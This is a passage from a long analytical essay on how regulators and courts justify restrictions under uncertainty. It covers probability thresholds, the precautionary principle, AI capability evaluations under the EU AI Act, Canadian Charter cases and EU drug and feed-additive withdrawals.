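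Information that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. If the high number were 180 instead of 420, the ban would never be the best choice, and knowing the true number would be worth only 3.2 million dollars. A government that did nothing during a year of study would also give up 60 million dollars on average, which it could avoid by requiring licences in the meantime. Delaying a measure makes more sense when it is hard to undo, for example because it would put the only manufacturer out of business.

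### Why the estimate cannot establish blame

Officials can use an estimate of 100 misusers to predict how much misuse will occur, but not who will commit it, which they need to know under the culpability standard. If they screened all users with a test that caught 90% of future misusers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, most people would call it a very good test.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
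|---|---|---|
| 100 misusers | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 other users | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,089 people flagged, 90 are misusers, or fewer than one in a hundred. Each flagged person is about 89 times as likely to be a misuser as before the screen, but is still almost certainly harmless. To reach Blackstone's threshold of 10/11, the screen could wrongly flag no more than nine of the 999,900 harmless users. Officials could run a second screen of the same quality on the people flagged, which would leave 81 misusers among about 181 people. This assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. If both flag people who buy several devices at once, both will flag the same locksmiths.

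The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar calculation for a murder trial. The defendant starts with a 1% probability of guilt. His blood type matches a stain at the scene, as it would for about 6% of innocent people. A witness says she saw him nearby. The probability that she would say this is 0.7 if he is guilty and 0.4 if he is innocent. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the probability of guilt to only 22%.

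The same flags lead to a different answer under the expected-harm standard. The average flagged person is expected to cause nearly $18,000 of damage a year. If a $500 identity check stopped every misuser it reached, checking all 10,089 flagged people would cost about $5 million and prevent $180 million of damage. It is reasonable to ask harmless people to undergo a check at that price, but it would be wrong to tell them or their employers that they had been identified as probable criminals.

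Even a very high probability may not establish blame. In a case devised by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. There is no other evidence. If a prosecutor charges one of the 100 at random, there is a 99% probability that the prisoner is guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict him.

Some defenders of probability thresholds say people should give up this intuition because courts trust eyewitnesses, who are often wrong. The philosopher Christian Dahlman offers a reason for keeping it. A court that convicted on such figures would treat the prisoner who stood aside the same as the others, so its verdicts would give prisoners no additional reason to stand aside. This reason also applies to many screens, since a woman flagged because of her age and postcode could not have avoided it by behaving better. It applies less to a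 DNA match found by searching a database, because the match concerns a trace that someone left at the scene. Some American appeal courts have accepted such a match as sufficient for conviction.

Unlike the prisoners, the people the screen flags may have done nothing yet. A perfect screen would justify stopping a future misuser, but on Duff's view of responsible adults, she would not deserve punishment for misuse she has not yet committed.

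### The average or the upper end

An estimated probability has a range of uncertainty, and a decision maker must choose which part of that range to compare with the limit. Some American courts have required proof beyond reasonable doubt that a person is likely to be dangerous. The legal scholar Fredrick Vars reads this as 90% confidence that the probability of reoffending is at least 50%. He calculated that one assessment tool would have to predict a risk of at least 65% to meet this standard. The gap between 50% and 65% protects the defendant from errors in the estimate. Christopher Slobogin, another legal scholar, says such rules may be a "sleight of hand" because they sound strict but may accept a fairly low chance that the person will offend.

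Safety regulators tend to resolve the same doubt in the opposite direction. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) discusses tests of "uplift", which is how much an AI model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. According to the paper, a developer may compare the limit with either the mean uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. If the interval overlaps the limit, the paper recommends more testing with a larger sample.

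Suppose the limit is 10 points of uplift, and a trial with 50 people finds an average of 6, give or take 6. The model passes if the standard uses the average but fails if it uses the upper end, which is 12. Quadrupling the sample to 200 people halves the margin to 3. If the average stays at 6, the upper end falls to 9 and the model passes under both standards.

The main advantage of using the upper end of the estimated range is that it gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, since a wide range counts against the model. Under a rule based on the mean, a dangerous model can pass a small, careless trial by luck, and the developer has little reason to run a better trial.

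The upper end can be too cautious, though, depending on where the limit came from. The tool's limit of 200 misusers already reflects the damage of misuse and the burden of a ban. An official who banned the tool because the number might be 420 would count the same danger twice, and would get an average gain of 20 million dollars instead of 60 million. The upper end makes more sense for a limit that marks the start of something intolerable and was set without considering costs. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety below limits of this kind. For a model that anyone can download, and that its developer therefore cannot recall, they suggest a limit around halfway to the ability of a human expert.

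### When nobody can give a probability

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Cost-benefit analysis works well for risk. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that the analysis becomes much harder when nobody can quantify the probability of a catastrophe, and that leaving the catastrophe out for that reason could seriously skew the result.

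Officials can sometimes choose a policy with only a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose they know that the tool has either 20 or 420 misusers but cannot agree on the probability of each. The ban is best only if the probability of 420 misusers is above 45%, and doing nothing is best only if it is below 1.25%. Officials who agree that the probability lies between these figures can choose the licence without agreeing on an exact value.

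Where even this is impossible, many governments appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that action against a serious danger need not wait for scientific certainty. Sunstein (2003) distinguishes weak and strong versions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The 1992 Rio Declaration is weak. It says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public.

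Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks no reasonable person could reject the weak version, but that it is still worth stating. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and even stronger evidence a restriction. This fits the calculation for the tool, where information became valuable before a ban did.

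Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Closing nuclear power stations avoids a possible meltdown, but people may then burn more coal, which also threatens health and the climate. If any possible risk is enough to forbid an activity, the principle forbids nuclear power, coal and doing without electricity. He thinks it seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For instance, they feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they tend to trust nature. Europeans have been more cautious than Americans about hormones in beef, and Americans more cautious about mad cow disease in donated blood.

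The objection defeats the strong principle as a rule for every choice a government makes. It is weaker against a rule that covers one kind of decision, such as requiring a company to show that its drug is safe before selling it. That rule gives clear instructions, so its critics have to argue that the instructions are bad, perhaps because patients die while they wait for the drug.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a more careful version, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* summarises. On his view, any form of the principle specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence, and a precaution to take when both are present. He adds two requirements, which he together calls proportionality, in a narrower sense than the courts use. Consistency requires that a form of the principle not recommend against its own precaution, and efficiency requires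 it to prefer cheaper precautions.

Under the consistency requirement, officials who adopt a rule closing nuclear plants because a catastrophe is possible must also apply it to the coal that would replace them. If coal could also lead to a catastrophe, the rule fails and they have to change it, perhaps by phasing out nuclear power only as fast as wind and solar can replace it. The requirement answers Sunstein's charge that precaution forbids everything, but people must still decide which harms count as catastrophes and how much evidence makes one plausible. Those decisions will settle most real disputes.

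Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, accepts precaution against catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. His anti-catastrophe principle says that when citizens face such risks, regulators may do best to follow "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Misuse of the tool is hardly a catastrophe, but it shows how the rule works. If n is 420, damage and burdens total 840 million dollars with no measure, 524 million with the licence and 436 million with the ban, so maximin selects the ban. The result depends on which outcomes are counted. An official who considered only what the measures might waste would choose to do nothing, since a ban could waste 76 million and doing nothing would waste nothing.

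The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin further, to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up by playing safe. He takes these conditions from John Rawls and also requires the threat to be realistic. For a useful technology, the third condition is the hardest to meet. It fails if people would lose a great deal by playing safe, and if they would lose almost nothing, they don't need a principle to justify being careful. Gardiner and Steel both allow precaution to override an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* sets out problems for views of this kind.

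### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Even with a probability, the standard is hard to apply to extreme harms, because the threshold C / (C + M) shrinks towards zero as M grows. Suppose a ban costs 100 million dollars, and someone claims that without it a technology might kill all 8 billion people on Earth. If each life is valued at 10 million dollars, M is 80 quadrillion dollars, and the ban is worthwhile if the claim has a probability above about one in 800 million. Nobody can tell such a probability from one a thousand times smaller, so people could get the restriction they wanted by claiming a large enough harm.

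American counter-terrorism after 2001 came close to this, according to *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books. Under the "one per cent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind described in a book, officials act on a threat if it is merely possible. Officials suspected al-Qaida of hiding the coordinates of its targets in digital pictures, and soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by a hundred. It also takes soldiers away from other places, where the danger may be greater.

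Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue from the precautionary principle that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They say there is no agreed probability of this, but that people generally accept it is not zero. A non-zero probability is too weak a ground, since almost any disaster anyone can describe has one. Their better evidence is a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as a nuclear war. These are opinions about what could happen rather than probabilities, but they make the danger much harder to dismiss as fiction.

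Sunstein requires a threat to reach some threshold of scientific plausibility before precaution applies, which excludes the wildest claims. It also helps to consider the small chance that a ban would itself lead to disaster. The banned technology might have led to a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and if that possibility is as speculative as the feared harm, neither should decide whether to ban the technology. But neither of these points justifies dismissing a small probability that rests on good evidence. A one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and it would be reckless to ignore that risk just because its probability is small.

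### How much testing may a regulator demand?

Testing can turn a speculative danger into an estimate, but it also burdens whoever must do it. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate the serious risks their models may pose. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much evaluation the law can justify. Their paper, published in *Science* in February, grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. Several of them work there, but they write in a personal capacity. They apply EU law's three-step proportionality test.

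The first step is suitability. A test must provide a minimum of information about the risk. To judge whether it does, it helps to consider whether the test resembles real conditions, detects meaningful changes in a model's ability, concerns the particular danger, and follows sound methods of measurement. A computer security quiz would fail to detect changes if it were so easy that every recent model answered it perfectly, or so hard that every model scored zero.

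For necessity, they compare tests by effectiveness and burden, which includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the company's systems. A test is necessary for its level of effectiveness if no other test is at least as effective with less burden. Suppose test A has a burden of 10 and provides 3 units of information, test B has a burden of 40 and provides 6, and test C has a burden of 50 and provides 5. Test C is unnecessary because B provides more information with less burden. A and B both remain, forming a Pareto frontier, and the necessity standard doesn't determine which to use. For the same reason, it didn't settle the choice between the licence and the ban.

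Balancing weighs the information a test would provide against the burden it imposes. Mougan and colleagues want regulators to consider the latest estimate of a model's risk, how confident they are in that estimate, the company's size, and how it plans to release the model. A regulator should also ask how far the company caused its own difficulties. If a firm leaves only three days for testing before a launch, its complaint that the tests take a week is weak.

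They recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones only if the earlier results justify it. Their example is the danger that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in public software. HonestCyberEval, a set of tests that points the model towards the faulty code, needs few resources to run. If a model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but success with it is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of security professionals and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws, which makes its results more reliable, and appears to need the most resources.

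Suppose a regulator must check 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A cheap test costs 1 unit per model and a thorough one costs 50. If the regulator runs the cheap test first and it flags all 10 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones, only those 30 need the thorough test. The total cost is 1,600 units, compared with 5,000 for testing every model thoroughly. This saving depends on the cheap test missing no dangerous models. It may miss one because the testers gave the model poor instructions, and Raman and colleagues list the difficulty of drawing out a model's full abilities among their reasons for a margin of safety. The cheap test also saves little on the most capable models, which it will usually flag for the thorough test anyway.

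Mougan and colleagues reconcile this procedure with the precautionary principle by giving considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. They admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure how informative a test is or to weigh that against its burden. The calculation for the tool suggests part of an answer. A test's information is valuable only if it could change what the regulator does, so even a very informative test may not justify a small burden if the regulator would allow the model anyway. Testing should stop when the burden of the next test would outweigh the benefit of the better decision it might produce. The company and the regulator will seldom agree on when that is, because the company pays for the tests and the public receives most of the benefit.

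## What must a regulator show before it takes a product away?

When a company and a regulator disagree about how much evidence a restriction requires, a court may have to decide. Canadian judges have mostly faced this question in cases about rights such as free speech, and European judges in cases about products. Both let governments act before the facts are certain but have had trouble saying how much uncertainty is acceptable.

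### From cogent evidence to a reasoned apprehension

A Canadian government that limits a constitutional right must justify the limit. In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada required "cogent and persuasive evidence" of what would happen with and without the measure. *Proportionality and precaution* (Friedman and Sangiuliano, 2025) shows that the Court soon relaxed this requirement.

In *Irwin Toy* (1989), a toy maker challenged a law against advertising aimed at children under 13. Nobody could show that 13 was the right age, but the court upheld the law because rejecting the legislators' figure would only replace one estimate with another. In *Keegstra* (1990), a teacher who had made anti-Semitic remarks to his pupils argued that the state could not prove that hateful statements harm anyone. The court agreed that such harm is hard to prove and relied on logic and common sense instead. Two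 years later, in *Butler*, which concerned a man whose shop sold pornographic videos, the court held that Parliament could ban obscene material on a "reasoned apprehension of harm", although research had not established that such material leads to harm against women and children.

The judges had to relax the standard somewhat, because no experiment could settle whether hate speech leads to persecution years later. But they did not apply the looser standard consistently. In *Thomson Newspapers* (1998), the government defended a ban on publishing opinion polls just before an election, arguing that inaccurate polls might mislead voters. The court called this speculative because the alleged harm lay outside Canadians' everyday experience, so common sense could not fill the gap in the evidence. Yet in *Bryan* (2007), the court upheld a ban on reporting early election results to parts of the country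 that were still voting, although nobody had shown that the results changed how people voted. Friedman and Sangiuliano find it hard to see why one fear was speculative and the other reasonable.

In other cases the court again asked for proof. It rejected a total ban on tobacco advertising without health warnings because Parliament had not explained why a partial ban would fail. It struck down the criminal ban on assisted dying, insisting on "demonstration, not intuition" when the evidence conflicted on whether vulnerable people would suffer abuse. The legal scholar Guy Davidov complains that deference to legislators has become a perfect tool for judges, "powerful when they want it, meaningless when they don't".

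### The pandemic cases

The problem arose again during the Covid-19 pandemic, when churches in Manitoba challenged limits on outdoor services. The scientific evidence could not rule out outdoor transmission, and the Court of Appeal sided with the government, partly because distancing and mask rules are hard to enforce outdoors. Courts in Saskatchewan and Ontario also invoked the precautionary principle, and according to Friedman and Sangiuliano, no Canadian court resisted the pandemic restrictions.

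Labelle Eastaugh, in *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights*, thinks these courts confused two ideas. He borrows a scale from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, which adds intermediate steps to Sunstein's weak and strong versions. Suppose a factory releases a chemical of unknown toxicity. The weakest version allows officials to regulate the releases. A slightly stronger one requires any regulation to keep emissions below the level at which anyone has seen an effect, with a margin of safety. The next requires the factory to install the best available technology unless it can show that there is no meaningful risk. The strongest requires officials to prohibit the releases until the factory shows that there is no meaningful risk.

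Under the weakest version of the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty doesn't rule out acting, but a government that relies on this version must still give a reason for its rule. The strongest versions treat uncertainty as the reason. Labelle Eastaugh shows how easily the weak version turns into a strong one. A judge who investigated the SARS outbreak in Ontario wrote both that reasonable precautions "need not" await scientific certainty and that they "should not". When an Ontario court later relied on his report in a Covid-19 case, it used only "should not", which sounds like a duty.

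The Supreme Court of Canada had the chance to settle this question in February 2026. In May 2020 Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, asked to enter Newfoundland and Labrador after her mother died there. The province had closed its borders to most non-residents and refused her, then let her in ten days later. The trial judge found that the ban limited her right to move around the country but was justified. A milder rule, such as isolation on arrival, was possible in principle, but the judge accepted expert evidence in the province's favour and described the precautionary approach as erring on the side of caution.

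The Supreme Court agreed unanimously that the ban was justified. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), a summary by its staff, the majority stressed that the province had acted quickly while cases were rising and scientific certainty was limited. But the judges declined to make the precautionary principle a separate part of the *Oakes* test. BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, explains that the majority thought the test was already flexible enough, since judges defer to governments on complex policy when the science is uncertain. Leaving the test unchanged avoids the confusion Labelle Eastaugh warned about, but it does not address Davidov's complaint, because the court did not say how far deference should go.

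### Deference in proportion to the danger

Friedman and Sangiuliano propose that judges defer most when the harm is both grave and likely, moderately when it is only one of these, and least when it is neither. Under their proposal, the government must produce some evidence of both gravity and likelihood, though it need not be conclusive, and judges apply the same scale of deference at every step of the test.

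Judges already weigh both the likelihood and the severity of harm in other areas of law. In negligence cases, a Canadian court found that a utility company had taken only a small risk by leaving a plainly visible 45-foot pole on a pavement with room to walk round it, whereas a man who poured motor oil on an open fire had taken a significant risk of severe injury. In bail hearings, even a high chance that a petty thief will steal again may not justify keeping him in jail, but a much lower chance of a violent attack may justify detention.

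In *R v Mabior* (2012), Canada's Supreme Court held that people with HIV can be guilty of aggravated sexual assault if they hide their infection and there is a "significant risk" of passing it on. Studies put the risk from unprotected vaginal intercourse between 0.05% and 0.26%, which the court considered sufficient. Yet it endorsed a lower court's view that a 1% to 2.5% chance of passing on hepatitis C was too low. On the expected-harm standard, these conclusions are consistent only if HIV is between four and fifty times as bad as hepatitis C, depending on which figures are right.

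The proposal is weaker at the necessity step. Friedman and Sangiuliano say that the graver the harm, the more readily a court should accept the government's claim that milder measures would not work. But knowing how deadly a virus is does not help a court predict whether travellers will obey an order to isolate. A better defence of their view is that choosing a measure that turns out too mild does more harm when the disease is deadly, so officials can reasonably demand more confidence in a milder option before relying on it.

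That defence must also consider the other mistake. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy holds that the more heavily a law interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. Friedman and Sangiuliano object that this could prevent governments from taking drastic early action against a catastrophe they do not yet understand. The criticism is fair to Alexy's rule on its own, but their scale has the opposite gap, because it sets the degree of deference without considering the burden until the final balancing step. In the threshold formula, C / (C + M), Alexy's rule concerns C, the cost of a needless restriction, and their scale concerns M, the cost of a missed danger.

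They admit that their approach reduces the vagueness without removing it. They say courts might still defer to the government on outdoor gatherings, because Covid-19 was severe and the risk outdoors was more than negligible. A judge who wanted to uphold the fines for meeting in a park could easily do so on their scale.

### An antibiotic in animal feed

In a 2000 communication, the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with measures already taken in similar cases. For example, a regulator that allows one food additive should not ban another on the same evidence. The Commission also said that officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, treat any measure as provisional, and review it as new data arrive. They may make the producer or someone else responsible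 for supplying the missing evidence.

The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, soon had to apply the principle to virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, making some medicines ineffective. In 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization and other expert bodies recommended ending the use of such antibiotics in feed, at once or gradually. The EU's Council of ministers then withdrew permission for virginiamycin and several others. According to the court's press release, reprinted by Times Higher Education, nobody had proved a link between these additives and resistance in humans at the time.

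Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the court to suspend the ban while its case went ahead. The court's president refused in June 1999 because economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the headline of the Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). Spanish associations of pig and beef producers supported Pfizer in the case, according to the Spanish text of the judgment, the Tribunal de Primera Instancia's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002).

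Pfizer lost in September 2002. The judges held that the Council did not need conclusive proof that the risk was real or of how serious it would be, and did not have to wait until people fell ill. But they also ruled out a measure based on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", quoted in *Precautionary principle*, a 2002 article in the German Law Journal. On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance rejected a challenge by the maker of bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics.

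The lower limit is useful even though the judges attached no probability to it, because a court that accepted a bare possibility would have to accept almost every ban. The Council had more than that, since independent experts had studied the danger and advised against the practice. The priority of health over economic interests is harder to accept. Taken literally, it would justify a ban that ruined any number of farmers to save one person a year. Möller criticised the same kind of absolute priority in the debate over lockdowns. In later cases the court said that precautionary measures must still be proportionate, so economic losses still count.

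### The slimming drugs

The clearest ruling against a withdrawal came two months after Pfizer's defeat. It concerned appetite suppressants, including amfepramone and phentermine, that act on the brain much as amphetamine does and that doctors in several European countries had prescribed for many years. The Court of First Instance's *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) describes how officials assessed the same drugs twice and reached opposite conclusions.

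In 1995 Germany asked the EU's committee of medicines experts to examine a suspicion that appetite suppressants cause primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and usually fatal disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. The following year the committee concluded that the drugs did cause it, but recommended keeping them on sale. Doctors were to prescribe them only to obese patients whose diets had failed, and for no more than three months. Belgium then reported heart-valve damage in people who had taken amfepramone or phentermine, mostly together with fenfluramine, another slimming drug. A working party found no evidence that amfepramone caused the damage.

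The committee nevertheless recommended withdrawal in 1999, and the Commission ordered it in March 2000. The test of whether the drugs worked had changed. New medical guidelines treated obesity as a chronic condition, so a drug counted as effective only if patients kept the weight off for at least a year. The table shows how the committee judged amfepramone each time.

| | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
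| Weight loss | 2 to 5 kg on average for this class of drugs | Modest, never above 5.1 kg |
| Long-term benefit | Unproven | Unproven |
| Pulmonary hypertension | Causal link accepted | Neither supported nor refuted |
| Meaning of "effective" | Short-term weight loss | Weight loss lasting at least a year |
| Recommendation | Keep, with restrictions | Withdraw |

The evidence of harm had, if anything, weakened, because later publications showed that the main study of pulmonary hypertension was inconclusive for amfepramone. Two professors who reviewed the file for the committee defended the withdrawal, arguing that people may accept a very high risk for a large benefit but no potentially important risk for a trivial one. Four committee members dissented. Because obesity was a significant health problem, they wanted to suspend the drugs rather than withdraw them, and to have the makers run trials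 lasting more than a year.

The court annulled the Commission's decisions because the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal of these drugs, which national authorities had licensed. It added that the withdrawal would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had that power. The precautionary principle requires a regulator to suspend or withdraw a medicine when new data raise serious doubts about its safety or efficacy and its risks no longer seem worth its benefits. The regulator need not resolve the doubts, but it must support them with "solid and convincing evidence". Both sides agreed that the data were the same as in 1996. A new test of efficacy could justify withdrawal only if it was based on new data or information.

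The judges allowed one exception, for a regulator that explains in detail why its original assessment was wrong. The Commission could not use it, because it insisted that it had been right to keep the drugs in 1996. It appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, and lost (*Case C-39/03 P*, 2003). Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) point out in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* that amfepramone and phentermine later returned to the EU market after long legal action, without any new information on safety or efficacy. Artegodan, one of the makers, also sued for its losses, and the court dismissed the claim in 2010. Salvatore (2017) explains in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* that an unlawful withdrawal does not by itself entitle a company to compensation.

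The demand for new data makes more sense as a protection against officials who change their minds without a reason than as a way to apply the expected-harm standard. Under that standard, a drug that does more harm than good does so whether regulators learned this from new data or from a closer reading of an old file. Doctors, patients and companies plan around a licence, and a regulator that can cancel it at will is hard to hold to account. The rule's downside was also limited, because licences ran for five years and regulators could review the drug at each renewal.

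### Why withdrawal differs from refusing entry

Under the European rules, a company must prove that a new medicine works and is safe before selling it. Once the company has a licence, the authority must prove that there is a ground for withdrawing it. This shift in the burden of proof has reasons unrelated to profits, though it is easy to mistake for favouritism towards companies.

Patients already taking a drug have arranged their treatment around it. A woman whose epilepsy is under control loses a definite benefit if her tablets are withdrawn, while a patient who has never had a new drug loses only a chance of benefit if it is refused. The Court of First Instance similarly said that, without solid evidence against a medicine, doctors should keep a wide enough range to choose the right one for each patient. The argument depends on whether there are good alternatives. In 1999 one of the experts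 who favoured withdrawal noted that two newer slimming drugs seemed suitable for long-term use, but one of them, sibutramine, left the European market in 2010 because of its effects on the heart.

A product on the market also has a safety record. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including a case, so the company may honestly report none. Once 200,000 people have taken the drug, about 20 will have died from it. A regulator therefore has to rely on estimates when it refuses a product entry, but can often use recorded harm when it withdraws one. Years of use without the predicted harm also count in the product's favour, if somebody was looking for it.

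Officials can also correct one mistake more easily than the other, since they can lift a needless suspension but cannot bring back a patient who has died. This supports a lower standard of proof for suspending a product than for withdrawing it for good. Suppose patients would lose 40 units of benefit if a safe drug were withdrawn permanently and 60 if a dangerous one stayed on sale permanently. Officials should withdraw the drug if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 40%. If most patients could manage on a substitute for six months, they might lose only 1 unit from a needless suspension of that length, compared with 9 from six more months of a dangerous drug. Officials should then suspend the drug if the probability exceeds 10%.

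European law did not draw this distinction clearly. The directive listed the same grounds for suspending a licence as for revoking it, although in an emergency a national authority could suspend a medicine before the EU reached a decision. Not every suspension is reversible in practice. A small firm with a single product may go out of business before the suspension is lifted, and patients who have switched to another treatment may not switch back.

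### How withdrawals happen

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched medical databases, textbooks and regulators' records for prescription medicines that regulators or makers had withdrawn for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, and people had attributed deaths to a quarter of the drugs. For each medicine, they identified the best evidence available before the first withdrawal.

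| Best evidence | Medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 5.8% |
| Non-randomised follow-up studies | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning about how the drug works | 56 | 12.1% |

A case report is a doctor's account of what happened to one or a few patients, with no comparison group. How much a regulator can rely on case reports depends on how common the reaction is without the drug. If a disease normally strikes one person in a million each year, 20 cases among 200,000 users can hardly be chance. If the drug instead causes 20 extra heart attacks in a group that would have had 1,000 anyway, case reports won't reveal the increase, and only a controlled study might. The share of withdrawn drugs for which case reports were the evidence fell from 85% of those launched in the 1950s to 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of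 those from 2000 to 2008, though that last group has only 26 drugs.

The median delay between the first published report of an adverse reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 it was three years, though for a quarter of those it was eight years or more. Onakpoya and colleagues found that reports were appearing sooner after launch, but that regulators were not consistently acting on them faster. These figures call for some caution because the record stops in 2013, so it cannot include a twenty-year delay for a drug launched in 2005.

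Delay can lead to many deaths. French doctors prescribed benfluorex to obese patients with diabetes from 1976. Reports of heart-valve disease began to appear in 2003, but the drug stayed on sale until 2009, and researchers have attributed at least 1,300 deaths in France to it. However, the review of 462 withdrawn medicines does not show how often regulators were right to wait, because it does not include how many of those medicines were harmless or how many others stayed on sale after similar reports.

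Regulators also disagreed with one another. They withdrew only 43 of the medicines worldwide, and 179 in just one country. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, since a risky malaria drug is more useful where malaria is common and alternatives are scarce. But much of it probably reflects how well each country monitors its medicines, as withdrawals were significantly rarer in Africa, where many regulators are short of resources. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* builds on the review to identify drugs that some regulators have withdrawn but other governments still list as essential.

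### Who has to prove what

Some scholars would make people who challenge a precautionary law prove that it is disproportionate. Friedman and Sangiuliano reject this because the government usually has more money and better access to the evidence than the person whose rights it has limited. The challenger would also have to prove a negative about facts that nobody knows. Labelle Eastaugh similarly objects to the strongest version of the precautionary principle because the Canadian constitution requires the state to justify limiting a right.

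Canadian courts have sometimes refused to accept precaution alone as a justification for restrictions, including in cases unrelated to the pandemic. In 2019 a Quebec judge ruling on a challenge by vape shops said that a government cannot justify a proven infringement of rights merely by saying it is acting out of precaution. In 2020 an Ontario court struck down a rule that denied a class of driving licence to everyone with only one eye, although the province had invoked the precautionary principle.

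In the slimming-drug case, the companies complained that the Commission had reversed the burden of proof by relying on doubts. The Court of First Instance disagreed because the authority still had to produce evidence for those doubts. The court was formally right, but in practice, the less a regulator must prove, the more a company has to disprove. If officials could withdraw a drug because a risk "cannot be categorically excluded", as the committee wrote about heart-valve damage, no maker could ever win. The judges prevented this by reading the phrase as a statement that evidence was missing, which did not support the existence of a risk.

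It makes sense to have a drug company supply the data, as the Commission's communication allowed, because the company holds the trial records and can pay for further studies. The regulator should still have to persuade a court that the data justify taking the product away. European law made it difficult to require new data on medicines already on sale, because a regulator could make further studies a condition of a licence only in exceptional circumstances. The makers of the slimming drugs had offered in August 1999 to run new trials. If the Commission had accepted and left the drugs on sale under the three-month limit in the meantime, it might have had the new data that the court found missing by 2002.

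## Can blame and expected harm be combined in one standard?

A regulator can withdraw a medicine without considering whether any patient is to blame. A tool that its owner can misuse or lose is a harder case, because some owners are careful and others aren't. Ignoring this difference seems unfair to the careful owners, but considering only blame leaves out most of the harm. Comparing two owners of the same tool tests the main attempts to weigh both blame and harm.

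Nadia and Greg both own the tool from the earlier example, which has a million owners and does 2 million dollars of damage each time someone misuses it. Nadia uses hers for work and keeps it in a safe. Greg knows what his can do, but he leaves it in an unlocked van and lends it to strangers without asking why they want it. Neither has ever misused the tool. Suppose 5,000 owners behave like Greg, and 50 of the 100 misuses a year involve their tools. The other 50 involve the tools of the 995,000 owners like Nadia, mostly after a theft. The chance that someone misuses Greg's tool in a year is then 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for Nadia's. The expected damage is 20,000 dollars a year from his tool and about 100 dollars from hers.

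### Blame for punishments, expected harm for rules

The simplest way to combine the standards is to use them for different decisions. The state uses expected harm to choose its rules, and blame to limit what it may do to people who break them. In the example, the legislature requires every owner to hold a 20-dollar licence and lock the tool away, because the harm these rules prevent outweighs the burden they impose. Nadia complies, and the state does nothing further to her. Greg breaks the storage rule, and a court may fine him up to the amount his carelessness deserves. Duff and Marshall's defence of licensing fits this arrangement, and so does the view that desert is only a ceiling on punishment.

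One objection is that a legislature can escape the ceiling by calling a punishment something else. It could charge Greg a "safety levy" of 50,000 dollars, or hold him in "protective supervision" for a year. *Penal subversions* (Zedner, 2016) describes how states use civil and administrative measures to evade the criminal process and its protections. In England, Birmingham's council obtained a long-term civil injunction barring six men from approaching girls under 18 in public, reportedly because it doubted that a criminal prosecution would succeed. One of the men was willing to accept the injunction until the judge announced that the man would be named.

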